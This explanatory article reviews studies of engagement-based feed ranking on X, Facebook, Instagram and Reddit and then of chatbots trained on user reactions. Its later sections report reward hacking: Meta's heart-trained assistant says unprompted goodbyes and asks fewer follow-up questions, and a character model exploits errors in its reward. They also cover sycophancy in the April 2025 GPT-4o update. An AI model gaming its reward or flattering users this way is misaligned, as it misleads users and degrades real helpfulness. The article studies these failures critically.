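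What people enjoy can also differ from what they think is good for them. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with ones based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the material they actually wanted, and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A platform that asks users "Did you enjoy this?" may therefore build a different feed from one that asks "Is this what you would ideally read?", even though both questions record stated preferences.

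The happiness figures for Milli's alternative feeds are probably close to a best case. The researchers knew each participant's answer about every tweet, while a platform would have to predict most answers from a small number of surveys. However, a platform would have thousands of posts to choose from instead of 20, perhaps including civil posts from political opponents that readers would welcome.

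### Personal values and replies on X

The audit by Milli and colleagues mixes tweets from followed accounts with tweets from strangers. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, separated the two and examined which posts from followed accounts X was more likely to promote to the ranked "For You" feed. The 715 participants were American users, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. The data come from September and October 2024.

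The researchers had a language model rate how strongly each post expressed each of the 19 human values that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used in their re-ranking experiments. X was more likely to promote posts that expressed tradition, obedience to rules or the security of society, and less likely to promote posts about caring for others or being dependable. The researchers did not measure happiness or anger, and a caring post can be sad or a traditional one cheerful, so the results don't show whether X was less likely to promote pleasant posts.

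The study gives more direct evidence on whether reactions reveal what people want. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values, and the researchers compared each person's ranking of those values with the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed, and with the values that X promoted from among those posts. The average correlation was 0.30 for the followed accounts' posts and −0.15 for the values X promoted, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. So people had followed accounts that matched their values fairly well, but X's ranking tended to favour the posts that matched them less.

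The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the figure for Democrats was again clearly negative (−0.20), but the figure for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04). There is therefore good evidence of a mismatch for Democrats, but only weak evidence of one for Republicans.

To find out why, Epstein and colleagues recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to in the following 24 hours. They then calculated how well the values in those posts matched the participants' own.

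| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they also replied to things they objected to. A teacher might like ten posts about school libraries and write her only reply to a politician who wants to close them. If the ranking system weights replies heavily enough, it will show her more of the politician's posts.

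Replies were only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but under the weights that Twitter published in 2023, they could have influenced the feed as much as all the other actions together. A reply was weighted at 13.5, a repost at 1 and a like at 0.5, so the seven or so replies in every 100 actions would count for about 92 points. The other 93 actions would count for between 47 points, if they were all likes, and 93, if they were all reposts. This is a rough guide, because the software multiplies the weights by predictions and X may have changed the weights by the autumn of 2024.

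The evidence for this explanation is limited. The researchers had 961 labelled actions from 149 people, so if 6.8% of those were replies, the figures for replies depend on about 65 actions. The study also did not experiment with changing the weight of replies, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs to be tested directly. In an interview with 404 Media, Epstein suggested other reasons why Democrats might fare worse, such as a larger supply of right-wing posts on X.

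News coverage made the finding sound stronger than it was. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), people are more likely to react to posts they object to than to posts that suit them. The table shows the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement. Other headlines said that X promotes "ragebait" (posts written to make people angry), but the study did not measure ragebait. The study is better evidence that different reactions favour different posts than that posts provoking outrage do better than all others.

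### X's changes in 2026

X had already made its July change in favour of people who follow each other when the study appeared in August. In a response quoted by 404 Media, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said angry replies had been the largest reason people saw ragebait. He said X had given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost", which reduced ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level.

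If Bier is right, this is a large-scale test of the explanation Epstein and colleagues proposed, and it succeeded. But Bier published no data, did not say how X identifies ragebait, and may have had reasons to present the change favourably. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* says the reporter's own feed suggests otherwise. The size of the boost is also unclear, because the August code raises the weight of a reply from 5 to 20, which adds 15 but only quadruples it.

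Outside evidence about the change is anecdotal. In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, one user reports that 37% of the first 300 items in their feed came from accounts they followed, up from 27%. More posts from friends might well make a feed more pleasant, since people often use X to congratulate each other as well as to argue, but counting posts from followed accounts doesn't measure how pleasant the feed is.

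X has kept changing its algorithm. In October 2026, Musk announced two more changes that would make the feed less dependent on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. The audits of 2023 and 2024 are therefore good evidence of what ranking by engagement can do, but not of what X shows people today.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

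Audits compare feeds without altering what people see, but experiments can show whether the differences affect users. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked people's X feeds without needing the company's permission, moving hostile political posts up for some users and down for others. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says that people felt colder towards the other party when they saw more of these posts and warmer when they saw fewer. The expert compares the difference, about two degrees on a 0-to-100 "feeling thermometer", to three years of ordinary change in American attitudes.

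This experiment shows that moving posts up and down a feed can affect how people feel, so the extra anger that Milli and colleagues found probably does some harm. However, the experiment concerns only one kind of negative post. Moving hostile posts down makes room for others, which could be positive, like birthday greetings, or neutral, like traffic reports.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a chronological or a ranked feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more active and moved towards more conservative opinions. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

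That asymmetry may be another sign that ranking affects the chronological baseline too. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years will have followed accounts they found there, and those accounts stay in their feed after they switch to chronological order. If so, their chronological feed differs from the one they would have had without ranking, and an audit of long-standing users could underestimate how much ranking has changed what they see.

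Like Twitter's internal tests, the experiment also found more engagement with the ranked feed. Together with Milli's results, this suggests that a feed can keep people active without becoming more cheerful. Twitter's ranking kept people on the platform longer during the same period that it showed them angrier tweets without showing them more happy ones.

### Instagram and other platforms

In an experiment that Milli and colleagues discuss, Guess and colleagues (2023) studied how the ranking on Facebook and Instagram affected people's feelings about political opponents over periods of two weeks to three months, and found no significant effect. This seems to conflict with Piccardi's result, but Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile political posts, whereas Guess and colleagues tested the platforms' whole ranking systems, which affect every kind of post. The finding also doesn't show whether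 Instagram's ranking gave people more pleasant photos, because people could see more of them without changing their opinion of the other party.

The finding that ranking left happiness unchanged therefore comes from Twitter alone, and it may not hold elsewhere. The anger on Twitter was concentrated in political tweets, and a feed mostly about friends' holidays contains less anger to promote. Replies may also mean something different under a friend's photo, where most people write compliments. But Instagram users who follow news or political accounts might see much the same pattern as Twitter users.

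TikTok would be harder to audit in this way. Its software predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it, according to a December 2021 press report cited by Milli and colleagues. But people use TikTok largely to watch videos by strangers, so the newest posts from accounts they follow would be a poor guide to what they would see without the ranking. Researchers would have to choose another baseline, such as a random selection of recent videos, and that choice would affect how much amplification they found. They would also need people or software to judge the videos themselves, since a caption may not describe what happens on screen.

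## How reactions change what is posted and how others react

Audits capture only one moment, but over months people who post learn what gets likes, people who vote on posts see how others have voted, and readers pick up the mood of what they read. Each of these effects could make a small preference for positive posts grow, but also a small preference for angry ones.

### Learning from likes

A rat that gets more food for each press of a lever presses it again sooner, because it loses more food by waiting. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether likes affect people in the same way in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people, about half of them on Instagram and the rest on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

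Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, roughly eight hours less, when they had recently been getting likes at a high rate rather than a low one. On the forums, the difference was between 8% and 18%. Likes may not be the cause, since a holiday might bring someone both more likes and more to post about. So the researchers also had 176 people post memes in a 25-minute online session and controlled how many likes each meme got. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when their memes got 0 to 9 likes than when they got 10 to 19.

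This is rare direct evidence about Instagram, but it concerns how soon people post, not what they post. Timing alone could still change the mix of cheerful and gloomy posts. Suppose a cheerful user and a gloomy user each post ten times a month, and only the cheerful one gets enough likes to cut the gaps between posts by 18%. That user will then post about 12 times a month, and the cheerful share of their combined posts will rise from 50% to about 55%. If only the gloomy user gets those likes, the cheerful share will fall to about 45%.

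In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained software to recognise moral outrage, which they define as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They applied the software to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting.

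In two experiments with 240 people in total, participants repeatedly chose whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one, then saw how many likes it got. Over time, they learned to choose whichever kind earned more likes, so approval can make posts calmer as well as angrier.

Neither experiment included cheerful tweets. When Brady and colleagues repeated their Twitter analysis for negative feeling in general, the effect of likes and shares was smaller among politically engaged users and absent among other users. People may learn that their followers like outrage about a particular scandal and still not become more negative about everything else.

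Likes may also have the least influence on the people who post most. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) found in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* that a mixture of habit and learning from likes best explained the timing of posts by 2,696 Twitter users. Frequent posters acted more out of habit. Brady and colleagues likewise found that recent feedback had less effect on users who had been tweeting for longer.

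People can adapt without getting any likes. In Brady's experiments, some participants first scrolled through a feed in which three quarters of the tweets expressed outrage. Most of them chose a tweet that expressed outrage on their first turn, before they received any feedback. People could therefore learn that outrage is normal from a ranking that shows them more of it, even if nobody rewards them for expressing it.

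### Following earlier votes

Readers often see how others have voted before they vote themselves. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the effect of this on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments a false up-vote, a false down-vote or no false vote.

After a comment received a false up-vote, the next reader was 32% more likely to vote it up, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. A false down-vote led to more down-votes, but also to up-votes from users correcting it. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that these two responses cancelled out in the final ratings.

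The researchers call this "positive herding", where "positive" refers to the vote rather than the tone of the comment. An early up-vote could help a furious comment as much as a kind one. According to MIT News, herding occurred under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under stories in the "fun" or "general news" categories, which gives little reason to think that cheerful material benefits most.

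The correction of down-votes may also be peculiar to that site. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar experiments on Reddit:

| False vote | Final score of posts | Final score of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Up-vote | 11% higher | No clear difference |
| Down-vote | 5% lower | 37% lower |

One possible reason for the different results is that Reddit ranks comments by score, whereas Glenski and Weninger say the ranking in the earlier experiment was based only on time. On Reddit, a down-vote can move a comment out of sight before anyone offsets it with an up-vote. The Reddit averages are also less certain than they look, because a few posts and comments had extremely high scores.

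A post's position affects whether people choose it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular posts in different orders and asked which they would like to read more about. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40%, although few participants said that position had influenced them. Showing or hiding the numbers of votes and comments made no significant difference. But all these posts were already popular, so the numbers were little help in choosing between them.

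### Votes as training data

Developers need *labels* to train a recommender or a reward model. These are the correct answers that the model learns to predict. If developers use final scores as labels, the model learns from early luck and position as well as from what people like. Suppose readers would like two comments equally, but one happens to get an early up-vote and finishes with 25 points instead of 20. The model will learn to score that comment higher.

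These errors would mostly cancel out over millions of comments if early votes were random, but they create a bias when one kind of content attracts more early votes than another. Suppose friends immediately up-vote 40% of cheerful posts out of politeness, but only 10% of other posts, and each early vote raises the final score by 25%. Average scores then rise by 10% for cheerful posts and 2.5% for the rest, so cheerful posts seem about 7% better liked even if readers have no preference.

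A recommender trained on these scores would move cheerful posts up, where more people would see and vote for them, and the gap would be larger in the next round of training data. The same would happen with political attacks if loyal supporters voted first. Developers can reduce the problem by comparing posts that appeared in the same position or by showing a few posts in random order, but readers may still copy the votes they can see.

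### Rain and other people's moods

Ferrara and Yang could not tell whether people on Twitter influence each other's moods or were alike to begin with. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) used the weather to separate these explanations in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*. Rain in Seattle can make people there gloomier without directly affecting their friends in Phoenix. If the friends' posts change on days when it rains in Seattle but not in Phoenix, the likely reason is what they read from Seattle.

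The researchers applied this idea to English-speaking Facebook users in the 100 most populous American cities over 1,180 days between 2009 and 2012. Software checked each post for positive and negative words, and a post could contain both. A rainy day reduced the number of positive posts by 1.19% and increased the number of negative ones by 1.16%. The researchers then used these small changes to estimate how one person's posts affect those of friends:

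| One extra post by a user | Friends' positive posts | Friends' negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +1.75 | −1.80 |
| Negative | −1.26 | +1.29 |

These are totals across all of a user's friends. If someone has 175 friends, one extra positive post leads them to write an average of 0.01 more positive posts each.

An extra positive post produced about 36% more positive posts than an extra negative post produced negative ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Positive posts also seemed to suppress negative posts more than negative posts suppressed positive ones, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Coviello and colleagues found no sign that future weather affected today's posts, and they checked that friends were not simply joining a conversation about the rain.

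This study is much better evidence than Ferrara and Yang's ratios that positive expression can spread more easily than negative expression. But it applies most directly to the mild changes in mood that rain causes, and outrage about a politician might spread differently. The study also measured what friends wrote, not what they liked or shared, so positive posts would not necessarily have the same advantage in a recommender trained on likes.

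### A small advantage, repeated

A simple calculation shows how much could depend on repetition. Suppose 36% of posts are positive, as in Ferrara and Yang's diffusion study, so the odds of positive posts to other posts are 0.36 to 0.64, or 0.5625. In each round, people's reactions and the ranking together multiply these odds by 1.1:

odds after n rounds = 0.5625 × 1.1ⁿ

After ten rounds the odds are about 1.46, which is a share of 59% (1.46 divided by 2.46). If nothing slows the growth, the share reaches 79% after twenty rounds and nearly 99% after fifty.

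Something probably would slow it. Readers may get bored with a feed full of good news, and users may mute accounts that post nothing else. (If angry posts were growing instead, advertisers might object to appearing beside them.) Suppose the multiplier falls as the share of positive posts rises above its starting level:

multiplier = 1.1 − 0.5 × (share − 0.36)

When the share reaches 56%, the multiplier is exactly 1 and growth stops.

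| Rounds | Positive posts, constant multiplier | Positive posts, falling multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 36% |
| 10 | 59% | 50% |
| 20 | 79% | 54% |
| 50 | 99% | 56% |

If boredom were twice as strong, with 1 in place of 0.5 in the formula, the share would settle at 46%.

The 1.1 is an invented number, and none of these studies measured the real multiplier. Small changes to it would greatly change the share of positive posts after ten rounds. With a constant multiplier of 1.01, only 38% of posts would be positive, and with 0.9, the share would fall to 16%. The strength of the counterforce and the length of a round are also unknown. A round could last a day or a year.

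The published effects measure different things, so they should not be used as multipliers. Brady and colleagues estimate that outrage rises by 2% to 3% after feedback doubles, and they suggest that this small effect can grow over time. But if feedback doubles once and then stays at the new level, their estimate does not imply a further rise of 2% to 3% every day. Ten such increases would require feedback to double ten times, for example from 5 likes per tweet to 5,120.

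The figure of 1.75 from the rainfall study can't be a multiplier for every round either. If each extra positive post led to 1.75 more, and each of those led to another 1.75, the tenth round alone would contain about 269 extra posts, and positive posts would soon have made up nearly everything on Facebook. The estimate may already include some of these later rounds, because friends can respond to each other several times in a day.

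### A loop that settles

In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) modelled the feedback between ranking and readers in more detail. Their imaginary platform has a fixed set of news articles. Readers arrive one at a time and are more likely to click on articles near the top and on those that suit their views. A reader who clicks may then "highlight" the article by liking or sharing it. Each click adds 1 point to an article's popularity, and each highlight adds η (eta) points. The platform then puts the most popular articles first for the next reader.

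In the simulations, people with extreme political views are assumed to highlight more, as several studies of Facebook have found. Raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and what people read from 2.4 to 3.6, and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. But these results depended on who highlighted articles. When moderates were assumed to be just as likely to do so, a larger η had the opposite effect and moved readers towards the truth.

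The model deals with political views, not mood, but its formula for long-run clicks also gives an idea of how a positivity loop might settle. An article's clicks are approximately proportional to:

1 + η × (highlights per click)

Suppose 36% of articles are cheerful, and readers highlight 10% of the cheerful articles they open and 5% of the others. If highlights have no weight (η = 0), cheerful articles get 36% of clicks. If η is 10, they get 43%. No value of η raises their share above 53%, because readers are only twice as likely to highlight cheerful articles and nobody writes new ones. On a real platform, authors who noticed the extra attention might write more cheerful articles, which would raise the limit.

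Germano and colleagues also consider advertisers who dislike misinformation and polarisation. Such advertisers may lead the platform to choose a smaller η, but as long as the platform also values engagement, it will still choose a larger η than would be best for keeping readers accurately informed.

A feedback loop between a recommender system and its users can keep them engaged without changing them much. In one scenario in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), all content takes one of two opposite positions. The simulated users like more than 90% of what they see, but the spread of their opinions stays largely the same.

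### Facebook after 2018

Some long-run evidence comes from Facebook, which in 2018 gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions in its ranking formula. Germano and colleagues compared surveys in Italy and the United States from before and after the change. People who relied on the internet for political information, and especially on Facebook, became more likely to report extreme views and more hostile to political opponents, relative to people who did not.

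Political parties noticed the change too. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that some European parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. An internal Facebook report mentioned parties that had "shifted to the negative". In an analysis for the Washington Post, also published by Stars and Stripes (2021), positive and negative messages from Poland's major parties both seem to have done well before 2018. Afterwards, negative messages were more likely to be widely shared.

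Other political events could explain part of these changes, and the evidence comes from politics, where angry posts already did well. Still, it suggests that authors can adapt to a ranking formula within a few years. If a platform ranked cheerful posts higher instead, authors might adapt to that too.

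## What happens when chatbots are trained on user reactions

People who post on social media can take months or years to adapt to what a platform rewards. A chatbot can adapt after a day or two of training, because its developer can directly change how it writes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its Meta AI assistant to get more hearts, which users can leave on a reply by holding a finger on it. The new versions got more hearts, and their replies became more cheerful. This is the most direct evidence that training on approving reactions can make text more positive, but the training also had side effects.

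### Predicting hearts

Users gave hearts to only about one reply in a thousand. Hearts were concentrated in conversations where people bonded with the AI, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing. People often used a heart to end a chat on a friendly note.

Han and colleagues collected a million examples. Each contained a reply, up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart or 0 if it didn't. A random sample of that size would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so they included extra replies with hearts until these made up 10% of the examples. They then trained a small language model, a reward model they call P[Love], to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart.

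As with a Like button, a reply that gets no heart is labeled 0 whether the user hated it or found it useful and closed the app. P[Love] is therefore trained to distinguish replies with hearts from all others, which is different from distinguishing good replies from bad ones.

P[Love] was fairly good at this narrower task, scoring a reply that got a heart above one that didn't about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, even though users often gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing.

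The replies the system ranked highest were encouraging, though not always sugary. One was "Keep shining your light!" Another used street slang to urge someone to leave "the thug life" behind.

### Training on the predictions

Han and colleagues used P[Love] to train a version of Meta's Llama 3 model that could already follow instructions. They combined P[Love] with a reward model for helpfulness, trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers, and another for safety, which penalised harmful answers. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. P[Love] had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

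Each reward model had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers, the reward model scored them, and the chatbot learned from the best one. Suppose someone says they have had a bad day, and the chatbot writes two brisk answers and two tender ones. If a tender one scores highest, the training makes tender answers more likely. A penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from the original model.

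The researchers then randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the results of this live test with the researchers' other measurements.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Replies that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
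| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 280 more hearts per million replies and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate version's increase is less certain and probably lies between about 1% and 19%. That range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

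A program that classifies sentiment rated the new replies as more positive, and the researchers noticed more exclamation marks in them. When a user said thank you, the baseline answered "No worries, take care!" and wished them a wonderful day. The moderate version wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". The length of replies changed by no more than 2%, so the new versions weren't getting hearts by writing more. Han and colleagues don't report how much the sentiment ratings rose, so the size of the change in tone is unclear.

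Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. This fits the idea that warmth caused the increase, since warmth probably matters more to someone describing a break-up than to someone converting ounces to grams.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero, but the differences between scores have a clearer meaning. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers using the *Bradley–Terry formula*, which turns a difference d between two scores into the probability that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring answer:

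probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The baseline scored 0.25 higher than the aggressive version, which corresponds to a 56% chance of preferring the baseline's answer. Its lead of 0.07 over the moderate version corresponds to 52%. The extra hearts therefore came with a noticeable drop in score for the aggressive version and a small one for the moderate version.

### Saying goodbye for hearts

The aggressive version had also learned to say goodbye to users who weren't ending the conversation. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the chatbot kept answering with some form of "Bye! Take care". Even the moderate version once answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

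This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score by exploiting features that correlate with the score, without improving the quality the score was meant to measure. People often give a heart at the end of a good conversation. In the training data, messages that included "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The good conversation probably earned the heart, but P[Love] learned to associate hearts partly with the farewell, which the chatbot could produce at any time.

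Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. People seldom leave a heart at a question such as "What's on your mind?", because it keeps the conversation open. But such a question may be the most useful reply to someone who has described a problem vaguely.

The goodbyes explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart, their rise from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would increase total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase probably came from other changes, such as the warmer tone.

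Whether the warmer tone was also reward hacking depends on what the hearts are meant to measure. If Meta wants people to enjoy chatting, a cheerful reply that they enjoy is a success. But if hearts are a proxy for good advice, a reply that gets one only for being cheerful raises the score without improving the advice. Either way, excessive cheerfulness is much less worrying than a chatbot that learns to manipulate people for their approval.

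### Are hearts a good signal?

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to come back. If the share of replies a user gave hearts to on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The researchers adjusted for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day.

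However, people who already enjoy chatbots may both leave hearts and return, so getting more hearts from them might not make more people return. The live test also changed the heart rate by far less than 10 points, with the aggressive version raising it by 0.028 points. Even if hearts did cause people to return, and the relationship held for such small changes, the odds of returning would rise by only about 0.02%. The researchers don't report whether users of the new versions came back more often.

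They also argue that P[Love] predicted how users would react. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, they compared each version's average P[Love] score on 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts when Meta tested that version on users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This makes P[Love] useful for checking a new version before release.

But none of those ten versions had been directly trained to get hearts. A chatbot trained to raise the score may do so in ways that earlier versions never used, and the score can then rise faster than the number of hearts. There are signs of this in the results, where the average P[Love] score rose by 18% in the moderate version and 33% in the aggressive one, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%.

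The correlation also shows only that P[Love] predicts hearts, not that hearts measure everything users care about. Han and colleagues warn that P[Love] used alone would give too much weight to "a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone". They recommend combining it with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety.

To prevent the unprompted goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training the chatbot to seek hearts only among answers with a high helpfulness score. This would stop charm from making up for a less useful answer, as it can when the two scores are combined in a weighted sum. A farewell would still be allowed when the user is leaving, but an unprompted "bye" should fail the helpfulness test. The method's success would depend on how well the helpfulness model recognises useless replies.

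### Why the effect is clearer than in feeds

Twitter's ranked feed in 2023 showed no more happy tweets than the chronological one, whereas Meta's chatbot became more cheerful when its developers trained it on users' heart reactions. One reason is that the chatbot's extra reward came only from hearts, which signal approval. Twitter's software also gave a large weight to replies, and people reply to things that infuriate them. Training the chatbot on a reaction like Facebook's Angry button might have had a quite different effect.

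A chatbot also isn't limited to what people have already posted. Suppose 20% of its answers are warm, and a warm answer always scores higher than one that isn't. If it writes four answers and the highest-scoring one is selected, the chance that the selected answer is warm is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If the chatbot then learns from its selected answers until 59% of everything it writes is warm, the next round of selection raises the figure to 97%. Selecting the best of several posts enlarges small differences in a feed too, but a recommender relies on people to write more cheerful posts.

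Real training is less extreme, because the scores overlap and the penalty for drifting holds the chatbot back. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), the mathematics includes this penalty. The paper is about chatbots that agree with false beliefs, but its result applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks:

new odds of the trait = old odds × (average of e^(βr) with the trait ÷ average of e^(βr) without it)

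Here r is an answer's reward, and β measures how hard the training pushes for reward. If warm answers make up 20% of answers before training and score exactly 1 point more than the others, their share rises to 40% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 2. If curt answers score 1 point more, the same training makes curt answers more common. This training can't select for a trait that never appears in the original model's answers, so such a trait stays at zero.

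Reward models may also favour pleasant words for reasons other than users' reactions. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten of them by scoring single words as answers to a question about the "greatest thing ever". Positive words scored higher than negative ones, and eight of the models also distinguished more finely between degrees of positive feeling than of negative feeling. The higher scores are to be expected, since "joy" is a better answer to that question than "plague". They don't show that the models would prefer cheerful answers to other questions, such as one about tax.

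*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Llama gave them to "Freedom". A reward model's scores can therefore reflect partly the text its underlying model was trained on, rather than the people whose reactions it was trained to predict.

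### Chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger

Meta has since published a longer account of training on people's reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters that users chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The share of its replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, as judged by a language model. Over the same period, preachy replies became less common.

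The main reward came from annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies, so users' hearts and thumbs can't explain most of the change in tone. Meta also changed many other things between versions. The result still suggests that a chatbot can become more positive when its developers aim for engagement, even if users' reactions are not the main source of reward.

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that these models were too easy to exploit to be used directly for training. For example, users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides were being polite, a problem similar to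 Han's goodbyes. Some predictions depended on the kind of conversation, such as romantic role-play, rather than the quality of the reply.

The team still used two of the predictions, whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation, to help choose the model's training examples. The second would probably discourage unnecessary goodbyes, which give people little reason to write back, but it could also encourage a chatbot to keep people talking when they would rather stop.

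Training that pushes too hard for reward can cause problems even when annotators supply the reward, as happened with version 12. A reward model based on user conversations scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement fell by 2.9% among people who used the characters. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model may be exploiting errors in the reward.

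A chatbot can start using more emojis even when it isn't rewarded for them. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They think the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. If so, a cheerful chatbot might become more cheerful partly by copying its own earlier messages.

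### From a warm tone to agreement

A chatbot can be cheerful without flattering the user, as in "Great question! No, the Earth isn't flat." But people often avoid contradicting someone they want to be kind to, and a model trained on human writing may learn to do the same.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote answers from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the new versions. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.) When users stated a false belief along with the question, the gap was 11 points.

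The researchers also trained three of the models on answers in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone doesn't explain the errors. Warmth is the likely cause, although the two styles may have differed in other ways.

None of this training used user reactions, but it gives a reason to worry about training on hearts, because Han's chatbot became warmer and P[Love] could barely distinguish true from false. Han and colleagues measured helpfulness and safety but don't report whether their chatbot made more factual errors.

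### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem on a much larger scale in April 2025. It updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later because the chatbot had become too flattering. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it isn't warranted.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous". It mentions that OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals in training, but doesn't say what role they played in this update.

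The fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), confirms that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also included other changes, such as to memory and the use of fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

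OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not claim that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone made GPT-4o sycophantic. The episode is good evidence that adding user feedback can contribute to flattery, but it doesn't show how much the feedback contributed, because OpenAI published no experiment that separated its effect from that of the other changes.

Later work supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question. This raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented people, so the effect of ChatGPT's real memories could be larger or smaller.

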